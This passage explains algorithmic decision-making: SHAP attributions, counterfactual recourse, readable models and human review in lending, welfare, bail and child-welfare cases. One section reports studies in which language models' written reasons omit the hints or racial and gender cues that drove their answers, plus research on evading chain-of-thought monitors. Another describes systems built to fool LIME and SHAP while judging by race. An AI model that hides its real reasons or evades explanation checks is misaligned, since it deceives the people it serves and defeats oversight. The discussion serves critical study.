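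Institutions can also steer people by misleading them. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) analyses institutions that disclose one model and decide with another. A lender that wants deposits might announce that savings matter most, then base its decisions mainly on late payments. If Ana saved because of the announcement, she would be acting for her own reasons, but those reasons would rest on the lender's false claim.

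Not all steering is objectionable. Schools issue dropout warnings to change what happens, and courts remind defendants of their hearings to make them more predictable. Most defendants presumably want to attend, so a reminder helps them do what they already have reason to do. The higher interest charged to riskier borrowers makes it harder for them to repay as they intended, without giving them any new reason to default. Both groups become easier to predict, but only the borrowers lose some of their ability to carry out their own decisions.

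*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should stop treating performativity as a technical fault and stop looking for a stable point. It recommends continuous institutional engagement instead, because every applied model affects its surroundings. The lender's example supports part of this argument, since the evidence of harm disappeared exactly when the model became stable. But engagement will reveal the ten extra defaults only if it includes a comparison with borrowers who pay the basic rate.

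The loss in PR(θ) can measure anything the institution chooses, so the institution does not have to aim for predictability. A school could count dropouts instead of wrong forecasts. It would then have no reason to prefer a student who reliably fails to one whose future is uncertain, and it would count an accurate red label as a failure if help could have kept the student from dropping out.

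## How model explanations work and what they leave out

Ana's lender refuses her a loan because her score is 450 and the minimum is 500. If she asks why, she may want to know how the formula produced 450, which anyone who has the formula can work out. She may also want to know why people with records like hers default more often, which requires causal evidence about borrowers' lives. Or she may want to know whether the lender is justified in turning away a group in which 84% would repay, or in counting a late payment against her if she paid late because her employer did, and facts about the formula can't settle that.

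A true answer to one of these questions can be false as an answer to another. For example, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death in the pneumonia model, but it does not protect patients. Most explainable AI methods deal only with the model and its output, but the nine doctors and five teachers interviewed for *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) wanted 12 kinds of information.

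### Dividing a score among its features

A *feature attribution* divides a score among the inputs that produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his solution to predictions. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between one person's score and the average score.

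Let F be the set of all features, S a group of them, and v(S) the score one would expect for Ana knowing only the features in S. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when someone who already knows the features in S also learns feature i. The first bracket weights this change by the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Someone can learn three facts about Ana in six orders, and φᵢ is the average change from learning feature i over those six.

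If the formula is a weighted sum of its features, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between Ana's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 45, savings of 6 and 0.5 late payments, which gives an average score of 520.

| Feature | Ana | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 45 | 4 | −20 |
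| Savings (thousands) | 3 | 6 | 10 | −30 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | −40 | −20 |

The contributions add up to −70, which takes the score from 520 to Ana's 450.

Here the order makes no difference, but it does when features interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 60 points from anyone who has both low savings and a late payment. Half of all applicants have low savings, half have a late payment, and the two are unrelated, so the average applicant loses 15 points under this rule. When an analyst learns that Ana has low savings, her expected loss rises to 30 points, and when the analyst also learns of her late payment, it rises to 60. In this order, low savings adds 15 points to the expected loss and the late payment adds 30. In the opposite order, the two figures swap. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each feature gets 22.5 points.

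Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score. A missing feature must get nothing. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's share must not fall. These conditions are reasonable, but they determine the contributions only after someone has chosen how to calculate v(S), which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

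The contributions depend partly on the comparison group the lender chooses. If the lender compares Ana with approved applicants only, whose averages might be 55, 7 and 0.25, the starting point is 580 and the contributions are −60, −40 and −30. Income then replaces savings as the main reason for the refusal, although both calculations are correct and describe the same formula.

The analyst also has to choose what to assume about correlated features. People who earn less usually save less, so an analyst who learns that Ana earns 40 might expect savings of 5 instead of 6. If the analyst counts income first, income then accounts for 30 points and savings for only 20. With this approach, even a feature that the formula never uses, such as a postcode, can receive a share of the points because it helps predict income. The usual shortcut is to treat the features as independent. This avoids the problem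 but requires evaluating the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a very low income with very large savings.

Calculating exact contributions can also take too much computing. The pneumonia model's 46 features can form about 70 trillion groups, so for most models software estimates the contributions from a sample of them.

### What would have changed the decision

Ana can do little with the knowledge that her savings lowered her score by 30 points. A *counterfactual explanation* instead describes what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

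Ana is 50 points short, and all of these statements about her are true:

- With an income of 52,500 euros instead of 40,000, she would have got the loan.
- With savings of 8,000 euros instead of 3,000, she would have got it.
- With no late payments and savings of 4,000 euros, she would have got it.

To find such statements, a computer searches for the smallest change in a person's data that produces the wanted score. The lender does not have to publish its formula, and the person does not have to understand it, so the method also suits a neural network that nobody could describe in a letter. But someone has to define "smallest". Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

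d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where x holds the person's actual values and x′ the changed ones. MADₖ measures how much feature k usually varies: it is the median distance of people's values from the median. A change of 5,000 euros counts for little if incomes differ widely and for a lot if savings hardly differ at all.

If the MAD is 10 for income, 2.5 for savings and 0.5 for late payments, Ana's options compare as follows.

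| Change | Distance without adjustment | Distance divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 12.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Savings up 5 | 5 | 2 |
| No late payments, savings up 1 | 2 | 2.4 |

The ranking reverses completely. If the lender's software reports only the nearest counterfactual, Ana will hear about either her income or her late payment, depending on which measure the lender or its supplier wrote into the code. A lender that also sells savings accounts might prefer her to hear about savings. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps, but somebody still decides which ones to include. None of the measures accounts for how hard each change would be for Ana, who may have a fixed salary and cannot undo a late payment.

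Wachter and colleagues saw similar effects when they trained a small neural network to predict the first-year grades of American law students from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. They looked for changes to a student's data that would make the prediction average. With a plain squared distance, the method produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, although such averages normally run from 0 to 4. With the distance given above, it left earlier grades unchanged and changed the exam scores. It also changed race to white for the two Black students among the five examples.

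This showed that the prediction depended on race. If the counterfactual had not mentioned race, the prediction could still have depended on it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the ways to reach a different result. If Ana's letter mentions only her income, her ethnicity could still have lowered her score. Wachter and colleagues point out that large-scale statistical comparisons are better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

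Counterfactuals are more useful for finding factual errors. If Ana learns that the late payment made the difference, and knows that the bank caused it, she has something specific to dispute.

### From a different score to a course of action

*Recourse* means the actions a person can take to get a better decision. A counterfactual is not always reliable advice about which actions to take. Ana's counterfactual has her earning 12,500 euros more, but it assumes that her savings would stay at 3,000 euros whatever she earned, so she may not need to earn that much more. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that advice must account for what else changes when someone acts.

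Suppose each extra thousand euros of income leads Ana to save another 200. An extra thousand then adds 4 points directly and 2 through savings, so she needs 50 / 6, or about 8.3 thousand more. Karimi and colleagues reach such answers in three steps:

1. *Work out what is particular to the person.* If savings = 0.2 × income + U, Ana's 3 thousand on an income of 40 means that U is −5. U stands for everything else that affects her savings, such as a high rent.
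2. *Change what she would change.* Set her income to 48.3 and leave U alone.
3. *Calculate the consequences.* Her savings become 0.2 × 48.3 − 5, or about 4.7, and her score reaches 500.

The side effects of an action can also work against a person. Karimi and colleagues mention that moving to a better-paid job raises income but also resets the length of employment, which many lenders count. An applicant who changed jobs to reach the income given in a counterfactual explanation could find that her score had hardly moved.

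One test of the idea used German credit records, with age, gender, loan size and repayment period as features. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to be 38, which meant waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 less, which would also have shortened the repayment period. Across 50 rejected people, the actions from ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the causal ones for a logistic regression model, and 65% more for a decision tree.

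The researchers measured "effort" as the size of each change relative to the range of the feature, so the comparison shows little about what people would find hard. They also estimated the causal links by fitting lines to the same kind of data, and no one tried out the advice. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. If Ana spends her extra income on childcare, she will save nothing and fall about 17 points short. But advice that ignores causes also depends on a causal assumption, that changing one feature leaves the others as they were.

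### A higher score without a better chance of repaying

Ana could also game the formula by borrowing money from her sister for a week to reach 500. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as a way to raise a bank balance. Their method looks for the easiest action that gets the applicant accepted, and that may well be a trick like this one.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish two goals that recourse can have. If x stands for the facts about a person, a for an action, Ŷ for the decision and Y for the real outcome, they are

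acceptance: P(Ŷ = 1 | x, do(a))

improvement: P(Y = 1 | x, do(a))

One example is a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts they do not have Covid. Cough drops improve the prediction by hiding a symptom, but they do not treat an infection, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of having one.

The researchers compared the kinds of advice in simulations in which they knew every causal link. Where gaming the model was easy, ordinary counterfactuals and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues both produced improvement rates close to zero. In a simulation of hiring programmers, for instance, both recommended only embellishing the applicant's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The method that aimed at improvement recommended getting a degree or more work experience. This advice took more effort to follow, but it still worked when a different model with similar accuracy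 made the decision, whereas the other advice mostly failed.

Not everyone will want advice that improves them. Ana may need the loan this month, and for her, a week with her sister's money is better than a year of overtime. If the rule used to refuse her is unreasonable, helping her satisfy it is also a poor substitute for letting her object. König and colleagues describe a person refused entry to an event because people from her country have a high predicted Covid risk. Telling her to get vaccinated might be good advice, but it would hide a reason she could contest. They therefore recommend additional explanations that show such reasons.

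Advice can also stop working because many people follow it. Suppose 8% of applicants who reach 500 points with real savings default, and an equal number of applicants then reach 500 with borrowed savings, 16% of whom default. The combined default rate is 12%, above the 9% at which lending stops being profitable if a default loses 5,000 euros. After retraining its model, the lender would refuse people with Ana's new score, including those who spent a year saving. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call advice *performatively valid* if an updated model still accepts the people who followed it, however many of them are in the new data. They prove that advice can fail this test if it involves changing mere symptoms of the outcome, or if such symptoms influence which advice people get. They recommend advising people to change only causes.

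A lender could also choose its formula and its advice together. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with artificial loan data and the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Formulas that allowed for people's responses had a lower error than one that ignored them, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly. But the researchers had to assume that the causal links were known. The outcome in the Taiwanese data was a score from another fitted formula rather than a record of who repaid, so the results do not show that any borrower became more reliable.

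### Models that people can read

An institution could avoid some of these difficulties by using a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. It must disagree with the original for some people, because otherwise it could replace the original. Those who rely on the explanation cannot easily tell which people these are.

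One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate reoffending. The company keeps the formula secret, and the questionnaire has more than 100 questions. In data from Florida, a list of three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check his own case in seconds, see that the rules treat young men more harshly than young women, and ask whether a court should do that.

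Rudin thinks readable models are usually as accurate as others for records with meaningful columns, such as income or age, though many people assume they are less accurate. *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which covered 71 studies, supports her view for medicine. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the more complex methods were on average no better at separating patients who had the outcome from those who did not. They looked better only in comparisons with a high risk of bias. But a logistic regression with hundreds of features is also hard to read, so the review supports simple methods more directly than it supports readable ones.

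In the pneumonia project, the neural network of the 1990s was clearly more accurate than the readable formula, but the readable model built two decades later slightly outperformed random forests. The earlier gap was partly due to the poor readable methods available at the time. Neural networks still have a large advantage on photographs, speech and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

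Simple rules may also be unfair. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2019) proves that, in its model of simplification, any simple rule can be replaced by a more complex one that is both more efficient and fairer to a disadvantaged group. A simple rule has to treat some different people the same. For example, a lending formula that records late payments but not their causes treats someone whose employer paid her late the same as someone who forgot. If late wages are common among poor applicants, the poor lose most from the simplification. The proof does not show that the lender has the data to find the better rule, or that anyone would notice if that rule went wrong.

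Ana's formula is already as readable as a model can be. Anyone who has it can calculate her score exactly and see how any change would affect it. But the lender may still keep it secret, the 40-point deduction may rest on a false idea about why people pay late, and 500 may be an unreasonable threshold.

### Explanations that disagree or conceal

Explanation methods can give conflicting answers even for Ana's formula. One common type calculates how much the score would change if a feature rose by one unit. It ranks the late payment first, at 40 points, then savings at 10 and income at 4, whereas SHAP ranked savings first. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first method measures sensitivity and SHAP measures distance from the average, but a letter that called both features "the main reason" would be misleading.

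*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on models trained on four real datasets. The methods often disagreed about the leading features, their order or their sign. The researchers also asked data scientists how they dealt with such conflicts. The data scientists had no established way of resolving them and relied on habits, such as trusting a favourite method. An institution could therefore run several methods and send Ana the most convenient result without saying anything false.

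*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty lies in the methods themselves, not only in inconsistent practice. Some methods, including SHAP, are both *complete*, meaning that the contributions add up to the gap between the score and the average, and *linear*, meaning that the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, these methods can be no better than guessing at showing how the score would respond to a change.

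Suppose the lender replaces "4 × income" in Ana's formula with a curve that still gives 160 points at an income of 40 and 180 points on average, but dips between 40 and 45 before it climbs. The contributions are still −20, −30 and −20. However, a 2,000-euro rise in income, which would have brought Ana closer to the loan under the old formula, now takes her further away. The attribution doesn't show this.

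The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in practice. Lenders can rule out this particular problem by requiring that the score never fall as income rises. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know, then testing it directly. To find out whether a higher income would help Ana, someone can run the model with incomes of 41, 42 and 43.

An institution could also deceive people deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how. LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP software also runs the model on altered data. Many of the altered records look unlike any real person's, so a program can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a system that judged real people by race alone but switched to a harmless feature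 whenever it detected an altered record. On data about reoffending, LIME typically ranked the harmless feature as the most important. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the system used two harmless features instead of one, but it could also fail to reveal the role of race.

*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) presents a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, which removes sampling error. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a test that detects when a system treats artificial inputs differently from real ones, and a way to correct the explanations. But *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that leaves the model untouched and changes which people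 go into the comparison group, so that a sensitive feature appears to matter less.

These defences help an auditor who can run the model and choose the comparison group independently. Ana can do neither, because all she receives is a sentence in a letter.

### The reasons that language models state

A language model that assesses an application can also write a paragraph explaining its rating. This looks like the explanation a loan officer would give, and Ana may find it easier to understand than a list of contributions. But the paragraph is also generated text, and it might not describe the computation that produced the rating. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it may leave out other things that influenced it.

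Researchers call a model's stated reason *faithful* if it matches what led to the answer. To test this, they change one thing in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on exam questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints pointing to an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that a hint had prompted it. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

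Hiring offers a closer parallel to Ana's case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several language models CVs that differed in signs of the applicant's race and gender. When the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Models also inferred race from indirect signs such as the name of a college. Their written reasoning gave no indication of this, so a manager who read every explanation would have found nothing wrong.

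*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test from hiring to loans and university admissions. It uses software to propose features that might matter, create pairs of applications that differ in one of them, and flag the features that change decisions but don't appear among the stated reasons. Besides race and gender, it found influences that few people would have thought to look for, such as how formally an applicant writes. Formal writing could be relevant to an office job, but it is harder to see why it should affect a loan, and applicants can't object to its influence if the explanation leaves it out.

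Other results are more encouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and measured how often they systematically gave the same answer to both, with an argument for it each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning. The same Claude model did badly in the test with hints, so a good result on one kind of unfaithfulness is weak evidence about another.

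Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without written steps (*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*). This is less reassuring for loan and job applications, because a model can rate them without writing out any steps.

An institution can run the same tests on its own cases. Because a model's ratings may vary from one run to the next, the institution could submit Ana's application many times with and without the late payment and compare the average ratings. This would show how much the late payment affected her rating, regardless of the explanation in the accompanying paragraph. The institution would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and the test would still miss the influence of any factor that nobody had thought to vary.

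## How human reviewers use predictions and explanations

### When a reviewer improves decisions

An officer who reviews Ana's loan application can improve on the system's decision only if she notices that it may be wrong. She usually also needs information that the system lacks, such as the reason for a late payment, and she needs the authority and time to override it. She also has to choose the right cases, because overriding a correct output creates a mistake.

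Suppose the benefits office that pays Lena's housing allowance uses a predictive system to score 1,000 claims, and investigators later find that the system classified 850 of them correctly. Three caseworkers each review all 1,000 claims.

| Caseworker | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 of 850 | 0 of 150 | 850 |
| Overrides often | 170 of 850 (20%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 770 |
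| Overrides rarely | 34 of 850 (4%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 876 |

The caseworker who often overrides the system catches most of its mistakes, and she is three times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. Yet the office ends up with 80 more mistakes than it would have without her, because so many more of the system's outputs are correct that she overrides more correct ones than wrong ones.

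Let a be the share of outputs that are correct, w the share of wrong outputs she overrides and r the share of correct outputs she overrides. She improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) × w > a × r

In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be right. w must be more than 5.7 times r when the system is 85% accurate and more than 19 times r when it is 95% accurate, so a more accurate system is harder to improve on.

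This calculation gives every mistake the same weight. If most of the second caseworker's overrides lift suspensions, she may save many honest claimants from losing their rent money, and the office could reasonably accept some extra overpayments in return.

Reviewers can rely on a machine's output too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow the output despite contrary evidence. *Under-reliance*, also called algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject output that is better than one's own judgement.

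### Hiring and lending professionals in Germany and Italy

Few studies compare the fairness of human, automated and assisted hiring (Kaya and Bogers, 2026). One of the largest is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first asked 528 people in the two countries to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" system's features included gender and nationality, which the "fair" system left out.

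Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. A third had no system, a third had the generic one and a third had the fair one. Those with a system saw a grade for each applicant and grades for separate characteristics such as education. The researchers told them whether their system could discriminate, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

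| Task and system | Average result of applicants chosen | Average result of applicants the system preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no system | 109.1 | |
| Lending, generic system | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair system | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no system | 59.1 | |
| Hiring, generic system | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair system | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The lending figures are units repaid on a loan of 100, and the hiring figures are numbers of correct sums. Without a system, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. Having a system did not help, because they mostly ignored it. Even when it favoured one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair system no more than the generic one.

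Without a system, the professionals were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose a woman than a similar man. The fair system removed this preference. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the generic system replaced the preference with discrimination against women, but the detailed results in the longer report describe only a reduction in discrimination against men. Both report that the generic system, which favoured Germans, made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair system did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

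The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this. The professionals took on some of the generic system's bias without benefiting from its accuracy, and their own preferences affected their choices as much with a system as without one. These findings do not fit the usual account, in which people obey the machine.

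The experiment is less informative about reviewers who know something the system does not, because the professionals saw only the characteristics that the model used. In interviews, 13 of them said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which they could not do in the experiment. The gains from following the system may also be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on applicants outside the training data.

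Reviewers' own accounts are a poor guide to how they use a system. How much the professionals said they had relied on it was unrelated to how often they followed it. Those interviewed also said that they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

### Why attention falls as systems improve

Reviewing claims for a year is very different from making twelve choices in an online experiment. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to people who supervise machines for long periods. An organisation automates a task because a machine does it better, then asks a person to judge whether the machine is doing it properly. Even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. People who no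 longer do the work also lose the skill they would need to take over.

The *control problem* is the tendency of a supervisor to stop checking a system because it is usually right. Research on pilots, ships' crews and drivers has found it in experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. It gets worse when people are also doing other tasks. People who supervise a less reliable machine tend to notice more of its failures.

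Some people substitute an easier check for a full review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers who supervise programs that write code (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Some found this code hard to review and treated passing its tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A caseworker could similarly check that a claim file is complete and take this as evidence that the score is right.

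Fewer mistakes can get through even when reviewers pay less attention, if the system becomes more accurate. Suppose the benefits office improves its system from 85% to 95% accuracy, and the share of mistakes that caseworkers catch drops from 40% to 10%. Leaving aside correct decisions that caseworkers mistakenly override, 45 wrong decisions in every 1,000 now get through instead of 90. But when the system gets a claimant's case wrong, there is only a 10% chance that a caseworker will notice. If the remaining mistakes mostly affect people with irregular earnings, Lena's risk of an uncorrected mistake is higher than the average.

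There are three conditions under which an institution might still use such a tool for important decisions:

- The system is so much better than a competent person that lapses in supervision hardly matter.
- The institution divides the task, so that people do work that keeps them engaged and the machine handles only parts that it does almost perfectly.
- The tool is plainly fallible but supplies something people cannot work out themselves, such as a pattern from thousands of past cases, and reviewers treat it as one piece of evidence.

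Risk scores in courts are an example of the third. Such a tool could gradually improve until judges stop questioning it, even though it still makes serious mistakes. The first condition is also hard to verify in lending, because a bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

An explanation could make an answer easier to check, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Recent experiments have found both effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or not. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

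The first result agrees with an influential earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Previous experiments had often used systems that were more accurate than their users, so people could improve just by agreeing more often. Bansal and colleagues chose systems about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school entrance test. People did better with the system's help than without it, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right.

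Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with a system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the system alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do best where people alone outperformed the system, perhaps because these people could tell when to trust it. Explanations made no significant difference on average.

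Explanations can help in some cases even when they don't help on average. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a system's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. This fits the later finding about sources, which also give people something to check.

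Lena's caseworker could receive either of two kinds of explanation. "Irregular income raised the score" is true, but she can't tell from it whether Lena was overpaid. If she instead reads "The system recorded an income of 1,900 euros in March, and the payslip shows 1,400", she can open the payslip and check. The second explanation is more about the facts of the case than the model's formula, and a caseworker can use it without statistical training.

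Even an explanation that a caseworker can check helps her catch only the kind of mistake it makes visible. If Lena's recorded income is correct but the system wrongly treats irregular earners as suspicious, the caseworker will find that every figure matches the payslips. To catch the mistake, she would have to reject the pattern the system relies on, and she is unlikely to know how often it has been wrong for other claimants.

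### Judges and pretrial risk scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must deposit cash bail with the court to go free or can be released on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and eight other facts, mostly about criminal history. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

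*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on about 1,900 cases from a trial in which the judge received the assessment for a randomly chosen subset. The judge's decision matched the assessment's recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 75% where the judge had. When the judge saw the recommendation and departed from it, the decision was usually more lenient.

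Measuring whether these departures were correct is difficult because nobody knows how a defendant held on bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The random assignment helps with this. Let N be the number of defendants who would return to court if the judge gave everyone a signature bond. N is unknown, but it should be about the same in two equally large random groups. In each group,

mistakes = (signature bonds for people who miss court) + N − (signature bonds for people who return)

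N cancels out when we subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the assessment, 150 people on signature bonds miss court and 600 return. In 1,000 cases with it, 148 miss court and 612 return. The assessment therefore prevents 14 mistakes, 2 of the first kind and 12 of the second, although the total number of mistakes remains unknown.

In the real trial, the assessment made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if its recommendations had replaced the judge's decisions. No case was decided this way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results, but for missed court dates and new violent crime, the judge did better across the whole range. The recommendations alone would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no problem. A language model's decisions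 were also worse than the judge's.

This does not contradict the earlier estimates by Kleinberg and colleagues that better forecasts could reduce both crime and detention. The Dane County recommendation comes from a simple formula and a cautious threshold, so some of its mistakes may be due to the threshold rather than the scores. The trial also treated a needless demand for bail and a wrongly granted signature bond as equally serious mistakes, which a defendant or a victim might dispute.

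The judge in Dane County apparently knew things that the formula left out, but judges elsewhere have often overridden scores less successfully. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges in a place where cases reach them almost at random, so they handle similar defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic details of a case.

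A court would make more mistakes overall if it let all judges freely override predictions than if it forbade overrides, but forbidding them would lose what the best judges contribute. To identify those judges, a court needs many decisions from each judge and a credible way to estimate outcomes that nobody observed. Few courts routinely do this.

Judges can also override a correct forecast for a good reason. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), Stevenson and Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia, where a risk score was meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Young people received high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges often treated them leniently, which weakened the score's effect on public safety. Many judges regard youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, and a forecast is not evidence that they are wrong. By the tracking condition,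 a system that lets judges act on this reason is under better human control than one that does not, even if it predicts less well.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to advice and how their responses vary between judges and courts.

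### Child-welfare hotlines

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. They see a risk score calculated from public records. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

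The workers had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They could do this because they had heard what the caller said and could look at the family's history themselves.

The fault was an accident, so the study comes close to a natural experiment. But the errors conflicted with other information the workers could see. If public records contain more about poor families because they use more public services, the score and the worker's own reading of the file could both exaggerate the risk, and the worker would see no inconsistency.

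*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial. Teams of child-welfare workers saw the score for some reports and not for others. When they had it, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by about 30%. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score left them more time to consider other features of a report, such as the details of the allegation. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The workers' judgments and the score were based on different information in this trial, whereas the professionals in the European experiment had no information to add to what the model used.

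Together, the two child-welfare studies suggest that review is likely to work when reviewers hear the allegation first-hand, discuss it with colleagues and have a recognised role in the decision, as the workers did. An officer who sees only Ana's score and the figures behind it has none of these advantages.

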